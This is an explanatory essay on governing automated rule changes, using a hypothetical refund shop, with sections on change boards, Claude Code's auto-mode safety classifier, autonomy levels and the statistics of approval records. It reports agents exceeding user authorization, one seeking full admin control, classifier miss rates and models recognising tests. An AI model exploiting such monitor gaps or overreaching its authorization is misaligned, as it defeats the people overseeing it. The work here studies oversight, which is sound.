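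A class is dangerous if it is wide enough to cover changes nobody had in mind. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. It says 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules with nearly the same effect, such as allowing any Python program. These rules cover a whole tool, which is much broader than the single procedure covered by a standard change. A class should also expire, perhaps after six months, so that someone has to review it. Until then, the manager can read a few installed changes each month to check that they are still the kind the shop meant to allow.

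### What outside approval does for software teams

Many companies send important software changes to a *change advisory board*, a committee outside the team that wrote them. DORA, a research group that is now part of Google, studied this practice in its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report. Respondents whose organizations required approval from such a board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers at delivering software. DORA found no evidence that these approvals were associated with a lower share of failed changes, but it did find support for the idea that more approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases, which fail more often.

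Almost 1,000 people answered the survey. DORA recruited them through email lists, social media and their own contacts, so they were probably more familiar with modern release methods than most. It grouped them by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure and what share of changes failed. It then used a correlation-based statistical model to relate their approval process to their performance.

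The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Waiting for a board makes a change take longer, and low performers are defined partly by slowness, so some of the link exists by definition. DORA also notes that organizations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. In that case the failures would cause the approvals, and a survey taken at one time can't show which came first. The finding about failed changes doesn't depend on speed, and earlier work gives it some support. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes *Accelerate*, a book based on DORA's earlier surveys, which reported no correlation between outside approval and the failure rate. But if struggling teams add boards, a board could reduce failures and still show no correlation, because the reduction would only offset the team's higher initial failure rate.

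The FCA's review, which relied more on records than on opinions, covered more than a million changes that 23 financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some rejected none all year. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. The boards may have been useful even so, because they get the hardest changes and teams may fix problems before the meeting.

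Smaller and more frequent releases did better in the FCA data too, which supports DORA's warning about large batches. Firms whose oversight arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents. But firms that did more of their work in the DevOps style, which joins development and operations and which DORA favours, had slightly more failures, though the FCA thought the sample too small for a firm conclusion.

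None of this is a reason to drop approval. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends review by a colleague, automated tests, and extra scrutiny for changes flagged early as high risk. It lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake. For the refund shop, this suggests having a manager who knows refunds approve changes, rather than a committee that meets monthly. The head of fraud is on another team but knows something about the $200 proposal that the manager may not.

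### An automated reviewer as a substitute

A program can also save the manager's time by approving some changes. Claude Code's *auto mode* does this for a coding agent's actions. It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, and it sends most other actions to a classifier, which caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's 1,053 testers did.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't bias the classifier's decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, mainly for security. Without those results, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name or made it up. Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the actions. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had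 plainly requested.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
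|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the tool usable, since blocking one harmless action in 12 would soon annoy people, but it also lets more overreach through. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because it used only cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards.

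In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A vague plan also makes it unclear what a human approver has agreed to.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This stops an agent from trying endless variations, but the count doesn't include actions that the classifier should have blocked and allowed instead, so the limit doesn't reveal when the classifier is too lenient.

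On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its paid plans. On 22 October it announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The case for the change is strongest for people who had turned approval prompts off, because any check is an improvement for them. Auto mode's classifier also doesn't get tired, and its block rate stayed flat however long a session lasted. Within Anthropic, it stopped an agent that had been asked to set up read-only access to billing but tried to get full administrative control.

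Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. It calls the classifier "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and advises people to review such work themselves.

The refund shop would also have to adapt the design. Anthropic's classifier compares each action with what the user asked for and treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user agrees. Nobody asked the refund program for a $200 limit, so its reviewer would need another standard for judging the proposal, such as a written policy requiring a fraud check for claims above $50.

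If this reviewer could only refuse proposals, it would make the shop safer but save little time. If ten of 200 proposals were harmful, Anthropic's error rates would leave about two harmful and 189 sound ones, and the manager would still have almost 32 hours of reading. Those rates may not apply to refund rules, but any accurate reviewer would leave the sound proposals in the queue, so the reading time would fall substantially only if the reviewer could also approve proposals.

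The shop might therefore send 20 proposals a week to the manager and leave 180 low-value ones to the program. About nine of the 180 would be harmful, and the program would miss one or two of them. Reading all 180 would take the manager 30 hours, which costs $750 at $25 an hour. The program is cheaper if the average missed change costs less than about $490, even assuming the manager would catch every harmful one. It is therefore the cheaper choice for a $2 increase that someone checks within a week or two, but not for the $200 limit, which could lose $20,000 in a month.

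## Autonomy levels and what each one permits

The same program proposes both the $2 increase and the $200 limit, but the shop has good reason to let only the smaller change go live without a card. It can put this decision in writing as an *autonomy level*, which is the degree of freedom people give a program to make one kind of change, within set limits, without prior approval. A level is a permission, although people often also use "autonomy" to mean how well a program does the work, which is a separate matter.

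### Capability and permission

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) separates two everyday meanings of "autonomy". *Self-sufficiency* is a machine's ability to manage without help, and *self-directedness* is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed, because a failure would have been so costly that a large team of engineers directed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

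The refund shop could make both mistakes with one program by asking the manager to approve every spelling correction, which the program does well, while letting the program set payment limits, which it does badly.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, describes how the oil company rates its AI agents on two five-level scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what it may do. The company rates the agent's capability first, then chooses a permitted level no higher than that rating.

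In two examples, the system's permitted level is lower than its capability level. The first system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and finish the whole job from a general goal, which is capability level 4. It runs under supervision, at permitted level 3, because a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems use. The second system helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It has capability level 3 but may only give advice, which is level 2, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record and wrongly sized equipment can't be replaced easily once it is down a well.

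The company can raise or lower either permission without testing the agent's abilities again. The examples show that a company can keep the two ratings separate. But Zheng and colleagues report no error rates, so the examples don't show that holding an agent back made it safer.

An agent's permissions may also need to be reduced even when its capability stays the same. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent that its owner tested in calm markets. When a market is severely disrupted, those tests become weak evidence of how the agent will behave, so the owner might cut its trading limits or allow it only to make recommendations. Shajari has tried the paper's method only on simulated trading.

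### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) set out the best-known recent scale for AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user, and they name each level after the user's role. To show that the level is a design choice, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same and change only that role. The request is for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

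| Level and role | How the work proceeds | What the user can control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and leads the research. The agent suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code. | Everything; the agent acts only when the user asks or approves |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan, and they divide the tasks between them. | The user can edit the plan and take over any task |
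| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and works for long periods, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. | The user can comment, pause the work and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action. | The user can approve or refuse, and can list in advance which actions need approval |
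| 5. Observer | The agent does everything and delivers a finished report. | The user can read the log and press an emergency off-switch |

The example supports the claim in only one direction. A developer can make a capable agent stop and ask, but can't make a weak agent do difficult work well by letting it run alone. A weak agent can still have a high autonomy level if its task is narrow. Feng and colleagues mention an agent that can only use a calculator but does sums all day with nobody watching.

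Other organizations have adopted the scale, and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it. The scale fits the refund shop less well because it assumes a user who has asked for something, and nobody asked for a $200 limit. The program plans its own work, which suggests level 3 or 4, but it can't install anything until the manager agrees, which suggests level 1.

The same label can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, includes a scale whose level 2 makes the AI a "consultant" that acts only when a person calls on it. At level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads. A policy that permits "consultant-level autonomy" could refer to either arrangement.

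### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. An outside body, such as a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would issue it. The developer would supply a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would then run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, so the developer would have to renew it.

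This could help a shop that buys its proposing program from a supplier and can't inspect it. But the certificate sets one ceiling for the whole agent, so it would treat spelling corrections and payment limits alike. An outside tester is also unlikely to know that the shop's fraud check depends on the $50 limit.

The proposed test, an *assisted evaluation*, also has a weakness. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it fails, a user gives approvals, then advice, then more help, until the agent reaches the pass mark. The amount of help determines its autonomy level. But an agent may need a lot of help because it is weak, rather than because its developers built it to ask. It would then get a low level even if nothing in its design makes it stop before a risky action.

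### A five-step scale for automated changes

For changes to live rules, a scale based on what can go live without human approval is more useful. Below, "step" means a level on this scale, to distinguish it from levels on the others.

| Step | What can happen without a person | What the person still does | If the person is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe only | The program reads past cases and keeps notes | Reads the notes, and thinks of and makes any change | The rules stay the same |
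| 2. Propose | The program files proposals with evidence | Decides, and makes the change by hand | Proposals expire and the rules stay the same |
| 3. Promote after approval | The program files a card, and the release program installs the text once a person approves it | Answers every card | Cards expire and the rules stay the same |
| 4. Promote within limits and report | The release program installs changes that fit the limits and reports each one, either after a veto window or immediately with a quick rollback | Reads every report, and objects or rolls back in time | Changes go live and stay live, unless the system waits for someone to confirm receipt |
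| 5. Promote within limits, with sampled audits | The release program installs changes that fit the limits and logs them | Sets the limits and reads a random sample | Changes go live, and nobody learns how many are bad |

The most important difference is between steps 3 and 4, and it resembles the difference between consent and veto on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. Up to step 3, a manager's absence only causes delay. From step 4 on, the manager approves limits in advance instead of approving each change, so the outcome depends on how well someone chose those limits.

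At step 1, the program might record that staff approve nearly all claims from repeat customers, but it makes no suggestions. This is a sensible place to start with a new program because the manager can compare its notes with their own judgment at no risk. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes a framework in which agents gain freedom one skill at a time, starting each skill with observation only.

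At step 2, the manager reads the $200 proposal and types in the new rule. Typing takes attention, which may help, but the manager could type $2,000 by mistake, and there is no hash to check that the typed text matches the tested text. Step 3 removes that risk but makes it easier to approve a change without thinking.

At step 4, the program could raise the limit from $50 to $52. A two-day veto window lets the manager stop the change before it affects any claims, whereas with a rollback the change applies immediately. If the manager took two days to restore the old limit, the shop would already have paid out roughly $70, at about $250 a week in newly automatic claims, and couldn't get that money back. The veto window is safer for payments, but a rollback works well enough for changes to the order of questions on a form.

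At step 5, the manager reads only some of the changes. Suppose the program makes 40 spelling corrections a month and the manager reads a random four. If one correction is bad, the manager has a 10% chance of seeing it. If five are bad, the chance of seeing at least one rises to about 43%. The manager can therefore discover a recurring error within a few months, but will miss most single mistakes. Step 5 suits only changes where a single mistake does little harm.

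*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for security software, puts the veto and the sampled audit on the same autonomy level. The refund shop should put them on separate levels, because a veto is of little use unless someone reads every report promptly, while an audit can wait until the end of the month.

Both steps are weakest when the manager is absent. The release program could stop installing changes and send cards instead if nobody has acknowledged the last two reports or completed last month's audit. A manager who approves every card without reading it is also absent in effect. This raises the program's *effective autonomy*, the freedom it has in practice, above the stated level. At step 3, it gives the program more freedom than step 5 would, because step 5 has limits and audits. Feng and colleagues similarly consider an agent that could earn money with one simple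 approval from a user about as risky as one that can do so alone.

### One program, several levels

The shop can avoid two costs by granting the program a separate step for each kind of change, instead of one step for everything. Suppose 12 of the 20 weekly proposals are spelling corrections. If the program is at step 3 for everything, the manager spends ten minutes reading each of those 12 cards, or two hours a week, which costs $2,600 a year at $25 an hour. If the program is at step 5 for everything, the $200 limit goes live without anyone reading it and could cost $20,000 in a bad month.

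| Kind of change | Step | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling in a refund email | 5 | Only in passages that a person has marked as containing no promises, amounts or dates |
| Reorder the questions on the refund form | 4 | No question added or removed; one change a week |
| Raise the automatic limit slightly | 4 | Never more than $5 above the last figure a person approved |
| Raise the automatic limit further | 3 | The manager and the head of fraud must both approve |
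| Change how the fraud check works | 1 | The program may read the results and keep notes |
| Change the approval gate or this table | None | People make these changes by hand |

How narrowly a kind of change is defined matters as much as the step assigned to it. "Wording changes" would be too broad for step 5, because replacing "you may receive a refund" with "you will receive a refund" changes only one word but makes a promise to every customer. If a proposal belongs to two kinds, the lower step should apply. Otherwise the program could include a new payment limit in an email correction and have the higher step apply to both.

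Ghanem reaches the same conclusion about security testing. He calls "should the tester be autonomous?" the wrong question because a tester's actions differ so much. Under his framework, a program may search for crashes unsupervised in an isolated copy of a system. It may attack the copy within limits that a person set. To attack a live system, it needs explicit permission for each target.

Two of Ghanem's five criteria are particularly useful for the refund shop. The first is whether a change can be checked independently of the program. A dictionary can confirm a spelling, but nothing similar can confirm a payment limit. The second is whether an adversary can shape the information the program works from. Fraudsters would gain nothing from influencing a spelling correction, but if they wanted a higher payment limit, they could file honest-looking $60 claims for two months so that the evidence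 on the card favours raising it.

Respondents in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, consistently said that the authority they gave AI varied within a single organization. One organization lets agents work out how old software behaves and modernise it, but people keep control of high-stakes decisions about overall design. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes an illustrative team that writes these differences into its workflow rules. The agent handles routine updates to outside software on its own because the team trusts its automated tests. It also builds a new refund feature mostly on its own, but it must ask about unclear requirements, and a person reviews the evidence at the end. It needs an approved plan before it changes the login system.

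Separate grants take work to maintain, and a table with 60 rows would probably confuse the people who rely on it. A shop can start with a few rows and leave everything else at step 3. *AI-GRACE* (2026), another framework for authorizing agents, also includes the safeguard in the table's last row: a higher level never lets an agent expand its own privileges.

### What a single ladder hides

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, object to designers using levels of autonomy to measure machines and to decide which tasks machines should take over from people. They think the ways people and machines depend on each other matter more. Two years later, Bradshaw and colleagues developed this criticism, citing a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The task force had found the definitions of levels irrelevant to the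 real problems of using autonomous systems, and it recommended that the department stop debating them.

Part of the case against autonomy levels is that a mission consists of many functions, and people and machines can share each one differently. Granting a separate level for each kind of change answers much of this objection.

Autonomy levels can't always be ranked. A program at step 5 that may raise the limit by $5 has less supervision than one at step 4 that may raise it by $50, but it can do less damage. Shajari treats one grant as higher than another only if it is at least as permissive in every respect. By that test, neither program's grant is higher. A report to the shop's owner that the program "went from step 5 to step 4" would sound like a restriction even though the possible loss had grown.

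The most serious objection is that moving up a step changes the human's task instead of removing it. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose owner no longer does the chore but has to set the robot's goals, monitor its progress and correct it. If the refund program moves from step 3 to step 4, the manager stops judging each proposal and starts checking whether live changes are causing harm. This may well be the harder job, and it requires sales and fraud figures and the ability to restore an old rule quickly.

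The manager also gets less practice and can lose track of what the system is doing. *From Here to Autonomy*, a review of research on automation, calls this a conundrum because the risk grows as a system gains autonomy and becomes more reliable. A manager who hasn't judged a payment rule for a year may not recognize a bad one in a report.

The program also depends on the manager's feedback. At step 3 it gets a reason with every rejection, but at step 5 it gets reasons only for the few changes in the audit sample. It therefore has less to learn from as it gains freedom, and the shop can't tell this from the step number.

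### Why levels are still useful for granting authority

These objections are strongest against using levels as a plan for designing systems or as steps that every system should move up. Sheridan, who co-wrote the original scale, seems to agree. According to Canellas and Haga (2020), he said in 2018 that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, is more optimistic about using levels in design and argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of the criticism.

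A shop that grants permissions has a narrower need, which is to decide beforehand whether the release program will install a proposal that nobody has answered. A full account of how the manager and the program work together would not settle that. Bradshaw and colleagues themselves point out that only people decide how to delegate authority, and that only people are held responsible for the results.

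Levels also help show where a mistake came from. On ExxonMobil's scale, failures at the supervised level are unwanted actions that a person may still catch or reverse. At the next level up, nobody supervises individual steps, and failures more often come from badly chosen goals or limits. In the refund shop, an investigation of a harmful change made at step 3 would start with the card and the person who approved it, while an investigation at step 5 would start with whoever set the limits.

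A short scale is also easier for lawyers, managers and engineers to use together, which is one reason Zheng and colleagues keep theirs to five levels. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), which proposes rules for AI agents in finance, calls its own five levels an "executive simplification". Each level summarizes a fuller profile, which includes reversibility, data sensitivity and how quickly a person can respond.

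The refund shop can do the same on a smaller scale by recording the human task next to the step. For small increases in the automatic limit, the record might read:

Changes to the limit are at step 4, with a two-day veto window that starts when the manager confirms receipt. The limit may rise to at most $5 above the last figure a person approved. The manager reads each report, checks the week's refund and fraud figures, and can restore the old limit without help. This takes about 20 minutes a week. If the manager is away, the deputy does it. If neither confirms receipt, the limit stays where it is.

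## What a record of correct approvals proves

Before the shop lets the release program install small limit increases without a card, it will want evidence that the proposing program handles them well, and the approval log is the obvious place to look. Suppose the manager has approved 299 proposals in a row and no problem has come up. That record could be strong evidence or nearly worthless, depending mainly on whether anyone would have noticed a problem.

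### An approved change can still be wrong

A change is approved when every required approver accepts it. It is correct if it does what its decision card described and causes no harm that would have led a well-informed approver to refuse it. The log shows only whether a change was approved. Some of the manually approved Claude Code sessions that Anthropic reviewed still contained serious harm.

The most direct way to check whether a change was correct is to compare its results with the forecast on its card. The forecast for the $200 limit was about 30 claims a week, averaging $120. After eight weeks, the shop can check how many claims it paid and how many came from fraudulent accounts. Christmas returns could push up claims of every kind and spoil the comparison. To avoid this, the shop could apply the new limit to a random half of the eligible customers and compare the two halves.

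Many changes, such as a reworded email, have no easily measured outcome. Those need an audit, in which someone other than the approver re-examines a random sample of changes, preferably before reading the manager's reasons. Rollbacks also give some evidence. If staff restore an old rule, the new one was probably wrong, though they may only have changed their minds about policy. The lack of a rollback is much weaker evidence, because perhaps nobody has checked the new rule.

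The outcome of an approval can take time to appear, so the record needs a "not yet known" verdict as well as "correct" and "incorrect". If fraud usually takes eight weeks to show up, a limit that went live last week cannot be counted as a success yet.

The shop also has to decide whether its record measures the program alone or the program and the manager together. Suppose 5% of the program's proposals are harmful and the manager stops 80% of those. Only about 1% of the approved changes will then be harmful, which is a good combined record. If the shop removes the manager's review, 5% of the changes will be harmful. To judge the program alone, the shop has to count every proposal and treat a harmful one as a failure even if the manager stopped it.

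### How many faultless cases are enough

Suppose for now that the shop always finds out whether a proposal was harmful, and that every proposal has the same chance *p* of being harmful, regardless of the others. The chance that one proposal is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* in a row are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A program with a harmful share of 5% has a 4.8% chance of producing 59 sound proposals in a row. After 59 faultless cases, the shop can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the harmful share is below 5%. For any other share, the number of cases needed is:

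**n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)**

| Claim at 95% confidence | Faultless cases needed | Time at 20 a week | Time at one a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share below 5% | 59 | 3 weeks | Just over a year |
| Harmful share below 1% | 299 | 15 weeks | Nearly 6 years |
| Harmful share below 0.1% | 2,995 | Nearly 3 years | About 58 years |

The last column matters because the shop grants autonomy separately for each kind of change, and most kinds come up much less often than 20 times a week.

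"95% confidence" means that a program with a harmful share of 5% or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean a 95% chance that the claim is true. Suppose the shop tested many programs, nine in ten of them had a harmful share of 5%, and the rest were perfect. About 30% of the programs that passed would be bad, because so many were bad to begin with.

Medical researchers use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at roughly 3/*n* after *n* cases without a failure, or 1% after 300 cases. It works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when the failure rate *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug companies now use it to state the highest plausible risk of a side effect that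 nobody saw in the trials. The rule slightly overstates the bound for short records. After ten faultless cases it gives 30%, while the exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives 26%.

### Nine in ten and 90 in 100

Most real records include some failures. A program with nine sound proposals out of ten and one with 90 out of 100 both have a 90% success rate, but the longer record is much stronger evidence about future proposals. The *Beta distribution* captures this difference with a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is, given the record. If the shop starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after *s* successes and *f* failures the curve is Beta(*s* + 1, *f* + 1).

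| Record | Curve | Average | Range with 95% probability | Chance that the true rate is above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | Beta(10, 2) | 83% | 59% to 98% | 68% |
| 90 of 100 | Beta(91, 11) | 89% | 83% to 94% | More than 99% |

The starting assumption is open to question. The shop already believes that about 19 in 20 proposals are sound, so it could start from Beta(19, 1), whose average is 95%. The average then becomes 93% after nine successes in ten and 91% after 90 in 100. The shorter record now looks better, but only because ten cases barely shift the shop's starting assumption. Anyone who reports such an average should also report the starting assumption and the number of cases.

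### When reviewers miss most of the errors

The calculations so far assume that every harmful proposal is eventually detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine medical studies, recommends that when a trial reports no side effects, readers ask how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the trial followed and for how long. The same questions apply to an approval log with no recorded errors.

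Suppose the shop learns about a harmful proposal only if the manager catches it, with detection rate *d*. The chance that a proposal adds a failure to the record is *p* × *d*, and the chance that *n* proposals add none is (1 − *p* × *d*)ⁿ. The table's middle column uses a harmful share of 5%.

| Detection rate | Chance of no caught error in 100 proposals | Upper bound on the harmful share after 299 with no caught error |
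|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 75.8% | 2% | 1.3% |
| 45.0% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 13.6% | 51% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 78% | 20% |

If reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful proposals, a program with five harmful proposals in every 100 has about an even chance of getting through 100 without a caught error. After 299 approvals with no caught error, which took the shop 15 weeks, the upper bound on the harmful share is about 7%, compared with 1% if reviewers caught every harmful proposal. The shop therefore can't rule out the 5% share it started with. To claim a share below 1%, it would need about 2,200 proposals with no caught error, which would take just over two years.

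The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's test of people approving coding commands. It is only an illustration here, because nobody has measured the refund manager's own rate.

If a later audit finds half of the harmful changes that the manager missed, the combined detection rate rises from 13.6% to about 57%, and the bound after 299 clean proposals falls to 1.8%. Without the audit, the shop would need about 1,250 clean proposals to reach the same bound, which would take nearly a year longer.

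### Counting until the record looks good

A shop might decide to let a program install small changes by itself after 59 clean cases in a row, restarting the count after each failure. But a program whose changes are harmful 5% of the time will eventually meet this condition, even if the manager catches every error.

If each proposal is sound with probability *s*, the average number of proposals before a run of *k* sound ones is:

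**(1/sᵏ − 1) / (1 − s)**

For *s* = 0.95 and *k* = 59, the program needs about 392 proposals on average, about 20 of them harmful, which takes under five months. If the manager catches only 13.6% of the harmful proposals, most of them don't reset the count, and the average falls to about 73 proposals, or less than four weeks.

This program has a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-case test on a single attempt that the shop planned in advance, but every restart gives it another attempt. The rule also ignores useful evidence, because 20 failures in 392 proposals indicate a harmful share of about 5%, while the last 59 cases alone suggest a much lower one. The rule does keep out very bad programs, since one with a harmful share of 10% would need about 5,000 proposals on average to pass, or nearly five years.

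Statisticians call the wider problem *optional stopping*, which means ending a test when the results look good. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes researchers who keep collecting data until their result passes the usual 5% threshold for significance. In a simulation from *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021), stopping this way raised the error rate of standard 5% tests to as much as 15%. The restart rule is worse because it is certain to pass the bad program if the shop waits long enough.

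### Fixed trials and sequential tests

One remedy is to decide before the trial starts how long it will run and how many errors it will allow. Allowing an error or two makes the trial longer but fairer to good programs, as these figures for perfect detection show.

| Length of trial | Errors allowed | Chance that a program with 5% harmful passes | Chance that a program with 1% harmful passes |
|---|---|---|---|
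| 59 proposals | 0 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 93 proposals | 1 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 124 proposals | 2 | 5.0% | 87% |

With no errors allowed, the good program fails nearly half the time. The shop will then be tempted to rerun the trial, which again gives a harmful program more chances to pass. A program with a 5% harmful share has about a 33% chance of passing at least one of eight separate trials of 59.

*The Digital Apprentice*, the framework in which agents gain freedom one skill at a time, uses a version of the fixed trial. It divides an agent's work into blocks of equal length that don't overlap. An agent can move up only if people corrected less of its work in the latest block than they did three blocks earlier, the correction rate is below a set limit, and a person authorizes the move. Fixed blocks are better than a run that can start anywhere, but each new block still gives the agent another chance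 to pass. Read literally, the requirement to improve would also hold back an agent that had never needed a correction, because its rate can't fall below zero.

A *sequential test* lets the shop check the results after every proposal without raising the chance of a false pass. Abraham Wald and other statisticians developed the method in the 1940s and 1950s. In Wald's version, the tester sets the stopping rule in advance, but newer methods control the error rate even if the tester stops for an unplanned reason. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains the newer methods as a bet against the claim under test.

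Here the claim is that at least 5% of proposals are harmful. The shop starts with an imaginary $1. Each sound proposal multiplies its money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each harmful one multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If exactly 5% of proposals are harmful, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. If more are harmful, the shop loses money on average. A fair or losing bet has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however often the shop checks. If the money reaches $20, the shop can reject the claim with 95% confidence.

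With no harmful proposals, this takes 73 sound ones, 14 more than the fixed trial. One harmful proposal adds about 39 to the number of sound ones needed but doesn't end the test. A program whose proposals are harmful 1% of the time reaches $20 after about 122 proposals on average, or six weeks. Two harmful proposals at the start would reduce the dollar to four cents. The shop could set a lower limit at which it gives up on the program.

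*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that a Beta curve is also safe to check repeatedly if the starting curve reflects the tester's actual beliefs. Problems arise when testers choose a starting curve for convenience, as many do.

No stopping rule makes up for weak detection. If 5% of proposals are harmful and the manager catches 13.6% of those, only 0.68% of all proposals count as failures in the betting test. The program would reach $20 after about 100 proposals on average, sooner than a program with 1% harmful proposals and a reviewer who catches them all.

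### What the count takes for granted

The formulas treat each proposal as an independent case, but mistakes tend to come in groups. If the program misunderstands what "delivered" means, every proposal that depends on delivery dates may be wrong. If proposals came in batches of ten that were either all sound or all harmful, a clean record of 300 would amount to 30 independent cases, and the bound would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

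Checks can also fail together, for example when a shop uses a second copy of the proposing model as its auditor. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested two copies of one model on 6,000 simulated retail and finance tasks, which included applying refund policies. One copy failed 39% of the tasks and the other 37%. If the failures had been independent, both copies would have failed on about 15% of the tasks, but both failed on 36%. Of the tasks that at least one copy failed, both failed 90%. Replacing the second copy with a different model reduced that overlap to 79%.

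In this test the second copy worked from the first copy's output, so it could have picked up the first copy's errors. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar overlap when the copies worked separately. The models were small and failed far more often than the refund program does, so the exact percentages may not apply to it. Still, the results suggest that the shop should give little weight to a clean audit by the same model.

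A record of correct approvals also proves less about the kinds of change that are rare in it. If 12 of the 20 weekly proposals are spelling corrections and one concerns a payment limit, a record of 299 correct approvals includes about 179 spelling corrections and only 15 limit changes. The whole record supports a harmful share below 1% for that mix, but the 15 limit changes support only a harmful share below 18% for limit changes. A program could therefore be trusted to change payments because of a record made up mostly of spelling corrections.

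A record is also evidence only about the version of the model that produced it. If the supplier replaces the model in week ten, the first 200 cases are evidence about a program the shop no longer runs. Conditions can change even when the model stays the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends repeating tests over time because an agent's reliability may decline unnoticed as conditions move away from those of the original test.

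Counting failures also ignores their size. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 would cost the shop $20,000. A run of 299 proposals has a 74% chance of including none of these, yet if every proposal went live, the expected loss would be about $20,800 a year. For harms this rare and large, a limit on what the program can change offers more protection than any record the shop could collect in a reasonable time.

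The last assumption is that a program that behaves well under review will keep doing so afterwards. This is uncertain because leading AI models can often tell a test from real use, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench*. However, recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

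### Measuring the reviewer with planted tests

The shop can replace the borrowed 13.6% with its own figure by planting tests. Someone other than the manager writes a harmful proposal with a complete card and adds it to the queue. The release program has a list of these proposals' hashes and blocks their installation, even if they have every approval. After the manager answers, the shop reveals the test.

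Suppose the manager stops 24 of 30 planted proposals. The estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. This shows that the manager does much better than 13.6%, but 30 tests are too few to distinguish a reviewer who catches 80% of bad proposals from one who catches 70%.

After 299 proposals with no caught error, the estimated detection rate of 80% gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the harmful share. The low end of the interval, 61%, gives 1.6%, which is the safer figure to use. Because that bound depends on two estimates, either of which could be wrong, the shop can claim about 92.5% confidence in it instead of 95%.

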